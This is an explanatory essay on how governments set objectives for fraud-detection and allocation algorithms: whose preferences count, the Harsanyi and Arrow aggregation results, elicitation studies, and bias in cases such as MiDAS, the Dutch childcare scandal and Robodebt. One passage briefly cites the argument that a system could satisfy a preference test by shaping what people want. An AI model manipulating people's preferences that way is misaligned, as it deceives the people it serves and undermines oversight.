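Suppose a department used the US survey's average to decide how many extra mistakes to allow. Because four-fifths of the respondents were non-claimants, the average would be only 1.2 points from the non-claimants' view but 4.7 points from the claimants'. It would summarize public opinion fairly but represent claimants less well. Departments therefore need to ask claimants directly and report their answers separately, because other people are poor at guessing what claimants think.

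The gap is modest, though. In one UK scenario the standard deviation of the answers was nearly 29 points, so even with a difference of about 6 points between groups, many claimants are keener on AI than many non-claimants. Counting every claimant twice would move the US average by only 0.8 points.

A larger problem is that the percentages are ambiguous. Respondents in the third study were told that officials wrongly reject 30% of claims, so "10% more" meant 33%. The two earlier surveys don't seem to have given a starting rate. There, "2.4% more" could mean 0.72 extra wrongful rejections per 100 claims if it is a relative increase on 30%, or 2.4 per 100 if it means percentage points, as Dong and colleagues describe it. A department that chose the wrong reading could therefore be wrong by a factor of more than three, regardless of whose views it used.

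Surveys of this kind have other limits. Nobody's benefits were at stake, and the respondents came from an online panel that people without internet access can't join. A planned study with Denmark's statistics agency may reach more vulnerable people. The UK survey also defined claimants as people receiving Universal Credit, so people the department had wrongly refused, who have the most direct experience of a false rejection, would have counted as non-claimants.

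The answers also don't provide a value for c. They show how people rank imaginary programs, not how much harm a rejection does, and respondents weren't asked about being investigated and then cleared. Those who disliked a program also tended to expect its use to lower their trust in the government, but they were predicting their own reactions. No survey can show that claimants ought to count for more, because that is a question of standing.

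### Which preferences to discount

Someone can have standing even if not all their preferences count in full. The easiest preferences to discount are those that rest on a mistake. A voter who believes that most benefit claims are fraudulent will want a very low threshold. In DWP's random sample, only 24 in 100 Universal Credit claims were incorrect, some of them because of honest mistakes. It seems reasonable to use the preference this voter would have after learning that. But Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that a fully informed person may still want something unethical.

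People can also adapt to hardship by wanting less. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum raised this problem for theories that equate welfare with getting what one prefers, and Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, raise it for AI. The claimants who put so little weight on speed may be an example. Perhaps they have learned from long waits to expect nothing better, or perhaps they have good reasons that nobody asked about. A department that assumed the first explanation might increase the weight on speed to protect claimants, but it would then be overruling them and moving towards what non-claimants wrongly believed they wanted.

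Hostile preferences seem to deserve no weight. John Harsanyi, an economist who helped put utilitarianism on a mathematical footing, wanted to exclude antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards everyone, so it can't oblige anybody to help satisfy ill will. If a voter wants benefit reviews to be humiliating because they think claimants deserve it, this approach would ignore that wish but still give full weight to the voter's other preferences.

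But someone has to decide what is antisocial. Baum notes that ideas about madness have changed enormously over time, and today's ideas may be wrong too. Whoever controls the filter can also control the result. Baum's later paper describes how someone could rig a system that follows society's values by giving standing only to allies, whose views the system would then treat as everybody's. A department could do something similar unintentionally by dismissing claimants' objections as complaints from people with something to hide. Motives are also hard to see, since a voter who wants strict checks to deter fraud may give the same survey answers as one who wants them to punish the poor.

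Harsanyi's rule is easiest to defend when it is narrow and excludes a preference without removing the person's standing. This avoids the worst of the abuses that Baum describes. Legislatures already do something like this. Under a ban on racial discrimination, a majority's wish to see an ethnic minority investigated more often carries no weight, however large the majority. The legislature made that choice in public, and nobody has to guess at motives to apply it. A data team that quietly drops survey answers it finds objectionable cannot defend its decision on those grounds.

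*Position* (2026), a workshop paper on AI alignment, proposes that AI systems aim for competence within limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness set in advance, and adapt to people's differing values only within those limits. A tax agency could accept this proposal and still have to choose which kind of error to pursue.

### The case against relying on preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that preferences in general, not just bad ones, are evidence about what matters to people and shouldn't themselves be the target of alignment, because people construct them from their values, reasons and social norms. Stated preferences also depend on the question asked. Most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that produces copyrighted stories, but their answer is poor evidence that the chatbot should do it. The benefit surveys have a similar weakness. Averaging a claimant's view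 of their own application with a taxpayer's view of a stranger's combines a personal interest with an opinion about policy.

A system can also change the preferences it later learns from. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that satisfying expressed preferences is a poor test, because a system could pass it by shaping what people want. Benefit systems have a cruder version of this problem. If fear of a false accusation stops wary people from applying, the remaining claimants will be more tolerant of checks, and a survey of them will appear to show growing acceptance.

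Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with standards suited to its role, negotiated by the people with a stake in it. A driverless car, for example, should follow the rules of the road. For a fraud detection system, the standards might include using only relevant evidence and giving people enough time to respond. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning from preferences works well enough for narrow tasks in which people readily trade one value against another. They also suggest giving priority to those most exposed to harm, partly because they tend to know more about it. The claimant surveys offer some support for that.

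The best-known defence of preferences comes from Stuart Russell, whose example is a household robot that learns by watching its owner. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* makes satisfying human preferences such a machine's only objective. According to *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a summary of part of Russell's book *Human Compatible*, he uses "preference" as economists do, to mean whatever a person would choose from the available options. This definition is broad enough to cover values. Someone who would give up money to live under fair rules prefers fair rules, and a negotiated standard is more evidence of what people want.

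That answers the objection that preferences are too narrow, but in public administration, behaviour can be a misleading guide to what people want. The IRS treats an unanswered audit letter as an admission, even though the letter may never have arrived. A machine that stayed uncertain about what people want, as Russell proposes, would at least have reason to consider that possibility.

A more practical advantage of preferences is that a department can use them to set numbers. It can't work out from a standard such as "investigate only with good reason" whether its threshold should be 0.25 or 0.75. If it doesn't ask people how they would trade off wrong payments against wrongful investigations, it will use the judgement of whoever sets up the software. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer this kind of worry by arguing that people can agree on principles more easily than on a way of comparing everyone's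 preferences. That is probably true, but agreement on principles helps least when a system needs a number. A sensible department would use negotiated standards to limit what its system may do, and preferences to set the numbers within those limits.

### Fair terms for people who disagree

Gabriel responds to moral disagreement by looking for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, rather than for the one true set of values. These principles might come from values that many moral traditions already share, such as human rights, or from asking what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society, an idea that the philosopher John Rawls made famous. Gabriel also considers voting and other ways of combining views, but doubts that these can settle who should have standing in the first place.

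Rawls's idea suits benefit checks well, because someone who might turn out to be a claimant, a taxpayer or both has reason to care about wrongful investigations as well as wrong payments. But the exercise only works if people can imagine a claimant's position accurately, and the non-claimants in the surveys couldn't, even when offered money to do so. A well-meaning committee of people who had never claimed benefits would probably make the same mistake, so claimants need to explain what is at stake for them.

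LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that it makes no sense to call a system aligned without saying with whom. LaCroix draws on economics, where a principal delegates a task and an agent carries it out, and divides the principals of an AI system into shareholders, who build, run, regulate, use or profit from it, and stakeholders, whom it affects. The groups can overlap, but a system that serves one well may serve the other badly. The advances model, for example, could suit the Treasury while failing a claimant whose payment is paused. LaCroix would therefore ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to achieve that.

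A system can act on preferences that not everyone shares, because a welfare function can weigh one person's loss against another's gain. LaCroix therefore moves too quickly from the claim that the preferences everyone shares shrink to almost nothing as the number of people grows to the conclusion that "the values of humanity" can't guide a system. But LaCroix is right that a system using a welfare function will have losers, and that describing it as aligned with society hides who they are.

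In later work with Geoff Keeling, Gabriel suggests that people who disagree about values might still agree on a fair process for making decisions. LaCroix replies that a fair process can reduce conflict over who decides, but can't make a bad proxy accurate or a secret model visible, and that people with more power and expertise will have more influence over the process. Even if Americans had agreed through a perfectly fair process on how the IRS should choose whom to audit, its confidential selection methods would have made it hard for them to check whether it kept to the agreement.

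## How can conflicting preferences be turned into one objective?

Once a government has decided whose preferences count, it still needs a rule for combining them, and sensible rules can give opposite answers on the same facts. Suppose five people would each have a utility of 0 without a policy. The policy would raise four of them to 1 and put the fifth below 0.

| Rule | The fifth person loses 3 | The fifth person loses 6 |
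|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Accept (4 votes to 1) | Accept (4 votes to 1) |
| Sum of utilities | Accept (4 − 3 = +1) | Reject (4 − 6 = −2) |
| Protect the worst-off person | Reject (−3 is below 0) | Reject (−6 is below 0) |

A majority vote ignores how much the fifth person loses, and a rule that protects the worst-off ignores how much the others gain. The second rule is also based on how well off people end up, not on how much they gain or lose, so it would approve the policy if the fifth person had started out rich enough to stay ahead of the rest. Adding up utilities counts both gains and losses, but it works only if a unit of utility is worth the same to all five people. If an official measured the fifth person's utility in units half the size, a loss of 3 would become a loss of 6 and the policy would fail, even though its effect on each person was the same.

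An intermediate position could give the fifth person's utility a weight of w and everyone else's a weight of 1. A loss of 3 then gives a total of 4 − 3w, so the policy passes as long as w is below 4/3.

### What Harsanyi and Arrow proved

The best-known argument for adding utilities up is an aggregation theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. It has three assumptions:

- Each person's preferences between risky prospects satisfy the axioms of expected utility. Roughly, the person can rank any two prospects, doesn't go round in circles, treats no outcome as infinitely good or bad, and doesn't reverse a preference when the same third possibility is mixed into both prospects.
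- Society's preferences satisfy the same axioms.
- If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, society is indifferent too.

It follows that society's utility must be a weighted sum of people's utilities:

W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

W must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant that makes no difference to any decision. By the third assumption, two prospects that give everyone the same utilities are equally good for society, so W can depend only on those utilities. If a fair coin decides between two policies, each person's expected utility is halfway between their utilities for the two, and society's must be halfway between its own two values. Only a function with no curve can satisfy this for every pair of policies, and such a function is a weighted sum plus a constant.

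Harsanyi's theorem does not determine how much weight each person's utility gets. Expected utility has no natural unit, so doubling all of one person's utilities and halving their weight leaves every decision the same. The proof therefore doesn't require comparisons between people, but applying the result does, because "equal weights" has no meaning until everyone's utility is measured in the same unit. Many economists refuse to make such comparisons. Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* defends them, partly by using an old idea that the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice could serve as a basis for comparison. Government departments mostly use money instead, which counts a pound lost by a claimant the same as a pound gained by a taxpayer unless someone adjusts for income.

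Critics have mostly attacked the second assumption. Suppose two patients have equal claims to one kidney. Tossing a coin seems fairer than choosing one of them outright, but a society that maximises expected utility must treat the two procedures as equally good. The economist Peter Diamond made this objection in 1967, and it is a serious one for any office that rations by lottery.

Kenneth Arrow, another economist, had asked in 1951 what a government can do if it knows only how each person ranks the options. Arrow proved that with three or more options and at least two people, no rule for turning individual rankings into a social ranking meets all of these conditions:

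- It produces a complete and consistent ranking, whatever rankings people happen to have.
- If everyone prefers x to y, society ranks x above y.
- Society's ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of a third option.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always become society's.

Majority voting fails the first condition. Suppose a benefits office must choose between hiring investigators, paying claims faster and helping people with their forms. A third of voters rank investigators first, speed second and help third. Another third rank speed first, then help, then investigators, and the rest rank help first, then investigators, then speed. Two-thirds then prefer investigators to speed, two-thirds prefer speed to help, and two-thirds prefer help to investigators, so every option loses to another.

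Arrow's theorem doesn't need comparable utilities because it uses rankings, which have no units. The impossibility arises partly because rankings leave out how much each person gains or loses. For example, the fifth person's ranking is the same whether they lose 3 or 6. Amartya Sen later showed that measuring how strongly each person feels doesn't remove the impossibility unless those strengths can be compared between people.

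Arrow's result doesn't rule out majority voting in every case, though. With only two options, majority voting meets all the conditions. It also works when the options lie along a line and people like an option less the further it is from their favourite, as they might with an investigation threshold. The median person's favourite then wins. But a consistent answer can still be a bad one. In the earlier example, a vote would set the threshold at the 0.25 that the non-claiming majority wanted, whether or not the claimants voted, while averaging everyone's estimate of the harm gave 0.46.

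### Getting the numbers from people

A weighted sum needs a number for each person's utility from each outcome. Researchers often get these by showing people pairs of cases and asking which should come first. They give each case a score, which is a weighted sum of its features, and look for the weights that best explain the answers. In the Bradley-Terry model, a common choice for this, the probability that someone picks case A over case B is

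1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two cases have equal scores, the person picks each one 50% of the time. If A's score is higher by 2, the person picks A 88% of the time.

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried this with a service that transports donated food and has to trade equity against efficiency. People with a stake in the service each built a computer model of their views, and the models voted on their behalf. The data cover 19 people, who each made 45 choices between recipients that differed in seven ways, including poverty, distance and how recently they had received a donation. Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and *WeBuildAI* found that designing the algorithm this way improved procedural fairness.

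Confidence in a model is weak evidence that it is accurate. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) later fitted simple models to the same people's choices, and the models correctly predicted about 80% of the answers that had been held back for testing. If such a model voted on a person's behalf, it would cast a vote that person disagreed with about one time in five.

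Such weights could also be useful in kidney exchanges, where patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors, and an algorithm looks for the best set of swaps. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, asked people which facts about a patient could properly affect priority, and then had people compare patients who differed on those facts. They used the resulting weights only to break ties between sets of swaps that the algorithm otherwise rated equally, which is a cautious way to use public opinion about who deserves a kidney. In their simulations, the order in which the weights ranked types of patient mattered, but the exact numbers made little difference.

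A study of transport to court gives preferences a bigger role. The public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, represents tens of thousands of poor clients a year, and a client who misses a court date can end up in jail. Free rides might help some clients attend. In *Learning to Be Fair*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021) calculated what would happen if the office bought rides where each dollar would raise attendance most. Rides cost less for people near the courthouse, and the county's Vietnamese residents tend to live further away. On a budget of $80,000, the office would spend an average of $7.40 on each white client and $5.38 on each Vietnamese client.

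Chohlas-Wood and colleagues asked 136 Americans, matched to the population on age, sex and ethnicity, about an imaginary county where Black residents live further from court than white residents. The vast majority would accept fewer court appearances overall to give Black clients more rides to court. On average, Democrats and Republicans both wanted about half the rides to go to Black clients, but people within each party disagreed widely. An official who used the average would follow a view that many people in both parties don't hold.

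A separate simulation built this kind of preference into an objective:

expected attendance − λ × (the gap between each group's average spending and the overall average, added up over the groups)

λ is the weight given to equal spending. The simulation set it to 0.004, so a $1 gap for one group counts as much as four missed appearances per 1,000 clients. The program started without information on whom a ride would help, so it tried rides, transit vouchers and no help on simulated clients and learned from the results. With a budget of $5 per client, adding the penalty for unequal spending cut the spending shortfall for Vietnamese clients by about $1 under each of three learning methods. Under one method, the shortfall fell from $3.36 to $2.21.

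However, the researchers chose 0.004 themselves rather than deriving it from the survey, which asked people how to share out rides, not money. The study gives good evidence that people hold such preferences and that a program can act on one, but it doesn't show how to get from people's stated preferences to the program's objective. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also point out that the law may forbid officials to allocate rides by race, and that judges could reduce jail time more simply by not ordering arrests for missed court dates. Tuning λ could not have identified that last option.

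### Answers that change from day to day

Surveys like these normally ask each question once, which assumes that people would give the same answer on another day. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by asking people online which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, including six that were repeated in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the repetition harder to notice. The analysis covers 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, which used more complicated patient profiles.

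In the second study, people departed from their usual choice at most 1% of the time on the three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and 12% to 14% of the time on the three that divided opinion. Only 5 of the 52 people answered every repeated pair the same way each time.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain these inconsistent answers, because people took longer over the ones that went against their usual choice. They wavered most when their estimated weights gave the two patients similar scores. The choice still matters to the patients, even when the person making it sees little difference between the options. Close calls are also the cases a researcher most needs to work out someone's weights. Setting a threshold has the same problem, because moving it only affects the cases near it.

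Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person from different days agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, not much more than the 73% for models of two different people. But this comparison makes people look less consistent than they are, because 60 answers are too few to fit a model precisely. Even models of simulated people who applied a fixed rule perfectly agreed only 89% of the time. More than half of the apparent inconsistency could therefore come from the fitting.

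The samples were small, and the participants had no personal stake in the decisions. Averaging over many people should cancel out random changes of mind, but it won't help if a news story about benefit fraud pushes everyone in the same direction. A department could check whether answers are stable by asking the same people some of its questions again a few weeks later, which would add little to the cost of a survey.

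### From preferences to consequences

Wojtowicz and colleagues show how a department that has a reasonable set of weights for each person can use them to build a single system while tracking who loses. They write about aligning AI models, but the mathematics applies to any system that repeatedly chooses between two options.

They assume that utility is linear, which means that each feature of an outcome has a fixed weight for each person and the person's utility is the sum of every feature multiplied by its weight. They then describe a system by what it delivers compared with tossing a coin. For each decision, they take the difference in features between option A and option B and multiply it by how far the system's probability of choosing A is from one half. The average over all the decisions the system faces is its impact vector:

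ψ = average of (features of A − features of B) × (probability of choosing A − ½)

A person's welfare is the inner product of their weights with ψ, which is the sum of each weight times the matching entry in ψ. If a food-donation system reaches places that score 2 points higher on poverty and are 1 mile further away than those reached by coin tosses, then ψ = (2, 1). Someone who values a point of poverty at 1 and a mile at −1 has a welfare of 2 − 1 = 1. Someone who values poverty the same but a mile at −3 has a welfare of 2 − 3 = −1, and would have preferred coin tosses.

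Wojtowicz and colleagues use Harsanyi's theorem to justify considering only weighted sums. Total welfare is also an inner product, between ψ and the average of everyone's weights, which makes the best system much easier to find. Welfare varies nonlinearly with a model's internal settings, so searching over those settings is difficult, but the possible impact vectors form a solid with flat faces. A weighted sum always reaches its maximum at a corner of such a solid, which standard software can find.

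To protect people, a designer can set a floor, or minimum level of welfare, for each person and look for the best system that leaves nobody below their floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this system also maximises an ordinary weighted sum, with extra weight on the people who would otherwise have fallen below their floors. Everyone else keeps their original weight.

In the five-person example, suppose a system adopts the policy with probability p, and welfare is measured relative to a coin toss. When the fifth person's loss is 3, the sum is highest at p = 1, where that person's welfare is −3 × (1 − ½) = −1.5. If their welfare has a floor of −0.75, p can't exceed 0.75. The extra weight that corresponds to this floor is 1/3, because the gains and the weighted loss balance exactly when the fifth person's total weight is 4/3.

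Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method on four sets of real choices about kidney patients, food donations, trolley problems (whom a driverless car should spare in a crash) and answers from language models. The language-model data came from 2,387 people. Maximising the sum of their utilities left some of them worse off than a coin toss would have. Floors prevented this but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it further. Most of that loss came from accommodating a few people whose preferences conflicted with nearly everyone else's.

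### The price of honest answers

People who know that an office adds up reported utilities have a reason to exaggerate. Someone who stands to lose 3 from the five-person policy can block it by claiming to lose 6. The other four can then get it passed by claiming gains of 2 each, and soon the reports no longer measure what people would actually gain or lose.

A random dictatorship removes the incentive. For each decision, the system picks a person at random and does what that person would choose, so nobody can gain by misdescribing their preferences. Taking a majority vote on each decision works as well, because with two options all a person can report is which side they are on. Both methods ignore how strongly people feel, however, and that can be expensive. Wojtowicz and colleagues measured how much total welfare a random dictatorship lost compared with the best possible system:

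| Choices about | Average split of opinion | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 83 to 17 | 15.7% |
| Language-model answers | 80 to 20 | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 76 to 24 | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | about 70 to 30 | 41.8% |

In these data the loss grew as opinion became more evenly divided. Wojtowicz and colleagues call the losses limited, which seems to understate the loss for the trolley problems. The trolley estimate is also the least reliable, because the fitted models predicted only 60% of the trolley choices held back for testing. Errors in estimating people's preferences would look like disagreement between them, so they would probably make the loss appear larger.

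A large majority does not guarantee a small loss, though. Random dictatorship does worst when most people slightly prefer one outcome and a few strongly prefer the opposite, and in theory there is no limit to the share of welfare it can lose. When the fifth person stands to lose 6, a random dictatorship adopts the policy 80% of the time, for an expected total of 0.8 × (−2) = −1.6. A system that added up honestly reported utilities would reject the policy, leaving the total at 0. Benefit checks may well fit this pattern, since most people never go through one and a small minority can lose their rent money.

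### Missing features and the power to set weights

A floor protects people only against harms that the data record. If claimants mind being treated as liars, but the records contain only days and pounds, the calculation could place a humiliated claimant above the floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that when features are missing, their guarantees apply only to the approximation.

Their assumption of linear utility seems less worrying. Adding squared terms, so that a fifth extra year of life could count for less than the first, raised accuracy on the kidney choices from 87.8% to 89.1%. But ignoring those terms when choosing the system reduced welfare by only about 1% for the kidney choices and at most 4% on the other data. There also isn't much accuracy left to gain on the kidney choices, because people contradicted themselves on 6.9% of the pairs they saw more than once.

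Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the weights and floors has a lot of power, but they leave open who that should be. A floor of 0 for every individual, though it seems decent, gives each person a veto over any system that leaves them worse off than coin tosses would, and in a benefits office some of those people are committing fraud. Floors for groups avoid that veto but can hide members who end up worse off. The coin toss is also a questionable benchmark, because claimants will compare a new system with the current one.

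A department that pools everyone's answers is still making these choices. Developers usually train chatbots on pooled human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, the result has the same average effect as picking a rater at random for each question. Whoever recruits the raters therefore sets the weights, perhaps without realising it. Copying the weights implied by past decisions is no better, because those weights may reflect ignorance or convenience.

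It may help to describe different groups' preferences before combining them. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, describe a society by several sets of values instead of one average. Their method groups people by their choices, looking for groups that represent their members well but differ clearly from one another. They tested it on choices between train journeys, a very different setting from benefit fraud. A department that used the method would still have to pick one threshold, but it could first publish how each group would judge the options.

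### Values that may not fit on one scale

All of these methods give each outcome a single number for each person. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that some choices can't be described in this way, and *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) applies her argument to AI. The argument starts with someone who tastes apple pie and lemon sorbet and finds neither tastier. If the two were equally tasty, adding whipped cream that improves the pie would make it tastier than the sorbet. Often it doesn't, even though the person likes the pie more with cream than without. The two desserts were therefore not equal, and Chang says that they are "on a par". No utility function can represent this, since any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

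The claims of two kidney patients could be on a par. One may have more years to gain while the other has waited longer, and adding a month to the first patient's gain may not settle the choice. Goodman thinks that competing definitions of fairness are often on a par too. On this view, no amount of data will reveal the correct objective, and people have to commit to one.

The people who kept changing their minds about kidney patients may have been facing options on a par, or they may have been indifferent. Chang's test could distinguish the two. An indifferent person should favor a patient as soon as that patient has slightly more to gain, while someone who regards the patients as on a par need not. Boerstler and colleagues didn't test for this. Other philosophers, including John Broome, think such cases only show that "better than" is vague, as "bald" is.

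A government has to act whichever of them is right, because the kidney must go to someone and the threshold must be some number. Officials can check whether the disputed part of the scale affects the decision. In the five-person example with a loss of 3, the policy passes for any weight on the fifth person below 4/3, so people don't need to decide whether that weight should be 1 or 1.2. Choosing between 1 and 2 does change the result. If people can't decide between those, another survey may not help, and someone who answers to the public should choose the weight and defend it.

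## Where does bias enter government data analytics?

A department can choose a defensible objective and still treat people unfairly, because its records may misdescribe some of them. Errors can come from how officials collect data, what they record as the outcome, which facts they give the model, what the rules do with those facts, and what happens once the system is running. It helps to know which stage is at fault, because a repair that works at one stage may do nothing at another. (A badly chosen objective, such as cost in place of need, is a separate problem that accurate records won't fix.)

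### Who gets into the records

Boston's Street Bump smartphone app found potholes by sensing jolts as residents drove and sending the locations to the city. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) uses its data as an example of a sample that differs from the population. If fewer poor people own smartphones, the city gets fewer reports from poor areas, and the roads there look better than they are. Checking the entries for accuracy would not have revealed this problem, because every reported pothole may have been real. Boston tries to correct for the bias.

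Crime reports have a similar gap, because victims in some places are less likely to call the police. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) simulated crime in Bogotá, then deleted some of it to match how often victims in each district report crimes. Two prediction methods both placed too few hot spots in the districts with low reporting, whatever the true level of crime there. If two districts each have 100 burglaries, and victims report 60 in one and 30 in the other, a model of reported burglaries will rate the first as twice as dangerous, and people in the second will get less protection than they need.

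Bias can enter when government records cover poor people more fully than others. Some American child welfare agencies use algorithms to help decide which allegations of abuse or neglect to investigate. Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, a law review article mainly about welfare fraud detection, points out that these tools draw heavily on records from programmes that almost only poor people use, such as public benefits, juvenile probation and youth services. Counselling that a family pays for privately does not appear in those records. If a model raises the risk score for every contact with a public agency, a family that relies on public services will score higher than a family with the same problems that can afford private help, and adding more records of the same kind would widen the gap.

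### What the label records

Models that learn from past investigations have selective labels, meaning that outcomes exist only for the people who were investigated, because nobody checks the other claims. The gap would do little harm if officials had chosen those people at random, but they usually investigate because something looks suspicious.

Suppose two groups have 1,000 claimants each, and 200 claims in each group are incorrect. Officials check 100 claims from the first group after tip-offs and find 60 incorrect. They check 100 from the second group at random and find 20. A model trained on these 200 checks would put the risk at 60% for the first group and 20% for the second, although the true figure is 20% for both. Checking more claims in the same way would reduce the model's statistical uncertainty without correcting its estimate for the first group.

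This problem is worse in police data, because a crime that nobody records looks the same as no crime. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tried to measure the gap between recorded and actual drug offences in Oakland, California. They estimated how many drug users lived in each part of the city by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched Oakland's demographics. The estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across the city, but in the 2010 police records, two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as places outside them.

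People don't always take drugs at home, so this comparison is imperfect. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession rather than dealing. That doesn't fully answer the objection, since police are more likely to find drugs on people in the street than at home. But the survey estimates would have to be very wrong to explain a gap that large.

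Even when every case has an outcome, the outcome may be someone's judgment. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation in which officers' biases led them to record crimes as more or less serious than they were. Wrongly upgrading 10% of crimes was enough to shift the model's estimates noticeably, while wrongful downgrading had to be more widespread to have a noticeable effect.

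In 2013, Michigan's unemployment insurance agency introduced MiDAS, a computer system that decided which claimants to label as fraudulent. It searched up to six years of records for discrepancies and posted questions to claimants' online accounts. Claimants had ten days to answer, but many had stopped claiming years before and had no reason to log in, and the agency didn't email, write or phone to tell them about the questions. MiDAS treated a failure to answer as fraud. According to Gilman, it accused more than 40,000 people in under two years, and a later review of over 22,000 of these findings concluded that 93% did not involve fraud. A model trained on MiDAS's findings would learn to label people as fraudulent when they don't check old accounts.

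### Features that stand in for a group

PredPol, one of the largest American sellers of predictive policing software, forecast crime from only the type, place and time of past crimes. According to The Markup (2021), the company maintained that leaving out race ruled out the civil rights violations associated with other systems. Lum and Isaac tested this by running PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's drug records for each day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across the groups. In a segregated city, a person's address is a strong clue to their race, so the algorithm could treat races differently without any data on race.

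No police force had used these predictions, and PredPol didn't offer forecasts of drug crime. The study is evidence of what the algorithm does with skewed records, but not of how skewed the records were in cities that bought the software.

A government can also introduce a proxy by choosing where to use a system. The Dutch government's SyRI program combined data from several agencies to look for welfare fraud, and Gilman cites research finding that it targeted areas with many low-income residents, migrants and people from ethnic minorities. Even an unbiased model would find fraud only in the neighbourhoods where officials ran it. A Dutch court later ruled SyRI unlawful.

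### Nationality in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used people's origins more directly. The Dutch state pays part of parents' daycare costs, up to 90% for low-income households. In 2013 the authority adopted an automated system to find fraud in claims for this benefit. According to Gilman, the system used past data to predict who would commit fraud, and it associated low incomes and ethnic minorities with higher risk. Its inputs included whether an applicant had dual nationality.

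Suppose the system flags any score above 0.5, and dual nationality adds 0.15. Two parents submit applications that are identical except for nationality and would otherwise score 0.4. The parent with one passport gets the money, while the parent with two scores 0.55 and is investigated, though neither did anything different. To avoid being flagged, a parent with dual nationality needs an application that scores 0.35 or lower before nationality is counted, while other parents can score up to 0.5.

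People of foreign descent were about 3.5 times as likely as others to come under suspicion. That ratio doesn't isolate the effect of nationality, because low income also raised the risk score and the two may well overlap. Deleting the nationality field would probably have narrowed the gap without closing it.

The authority accused up to 30,000 parents of fraud and ordered them to repay benefits and pay fines, which they often couldn't afford. In 94% of cases, the government could produce no evidence of wrongful intent. Parents had to prove their innocence, but they couldn't find out why they were under suspicion or what evidence was missing from their files. Some fell deeper into poverty, and some killed themselves. Child protection services placed more than 1,600 children in foster care, although that figure doesn't show how many would have stayed at home without the accusations.

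A parliamentary investigation criticised an attitude of mistrust that began with the assumption that 80% of recipients were fraudsters. Under the threshold rule, an official who puts each recipient's probability of fraud at 0.8 will investigate everyone, even if the harm of a wrongful investigation is high enough to set the threshold at 0.75.

The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte won the election that March. Compensation has been slow, and victims' other debts have kept growing.

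The harm fell so heavily on some groups because of the model, but a flag could ruin a family because wrongly accused parents faced a demand for money and had no way to contest it. If the authority had picked parents at random, it would have spread the accusations more evenly, but those it wrongly accused would still have faced the same demand.

### Robodebt and the invented debt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how a rule can produce false accusations from accurate data. To recover overpaid benefits, the government compared people's benefit records with their tax returns. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but tax returns gave only a yearly total. Staff had previously investigated any discrepancy, but Robodebt spread the year's income evenly over the fortnights and billed people for the difference.

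In a simplified example, a person has two jobs in a year, with a spell of unemployment between them. The benefit pays $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar the person earns above $100 that fortnight. The person earns $26,000 over the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

| Part of the year | Fortnights | True earnings per fortnight | Averaged earnings per fortnight | Benefit received per fortnight | Benefit due on averaged earnings |
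|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First job | 8 | $1,500 | $1,000 | None claimed | Not calculated |
| Unemployed | 11 | $0 | $1,000 | $600 | $150 |
| Second job | 7 | $2,000 | $1,000 | None claimed | Not calculated |

The person reported everything correctly and owes nothing. But averaging makes it look as if they earned $1,000 in each fortnight they didn't work, which would have cut their benefit by 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $450. Over 11 fortnights, this creates a debt of $4,950.

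These errors don't cancel out, because people mostly claim in the fortnights when they earn least, and averaging moves income into those fortnights. The error would be zero for someone on a steady wage all year but large for casual and seasonal workers. The rule is therefore biased against people with irregular work, even though it contains no information about any group. MiDAS made a similar mistake in Michigan, where it averaged quarterly earnings across weeks and treated people who had honestly reported a week without pay as frauds.

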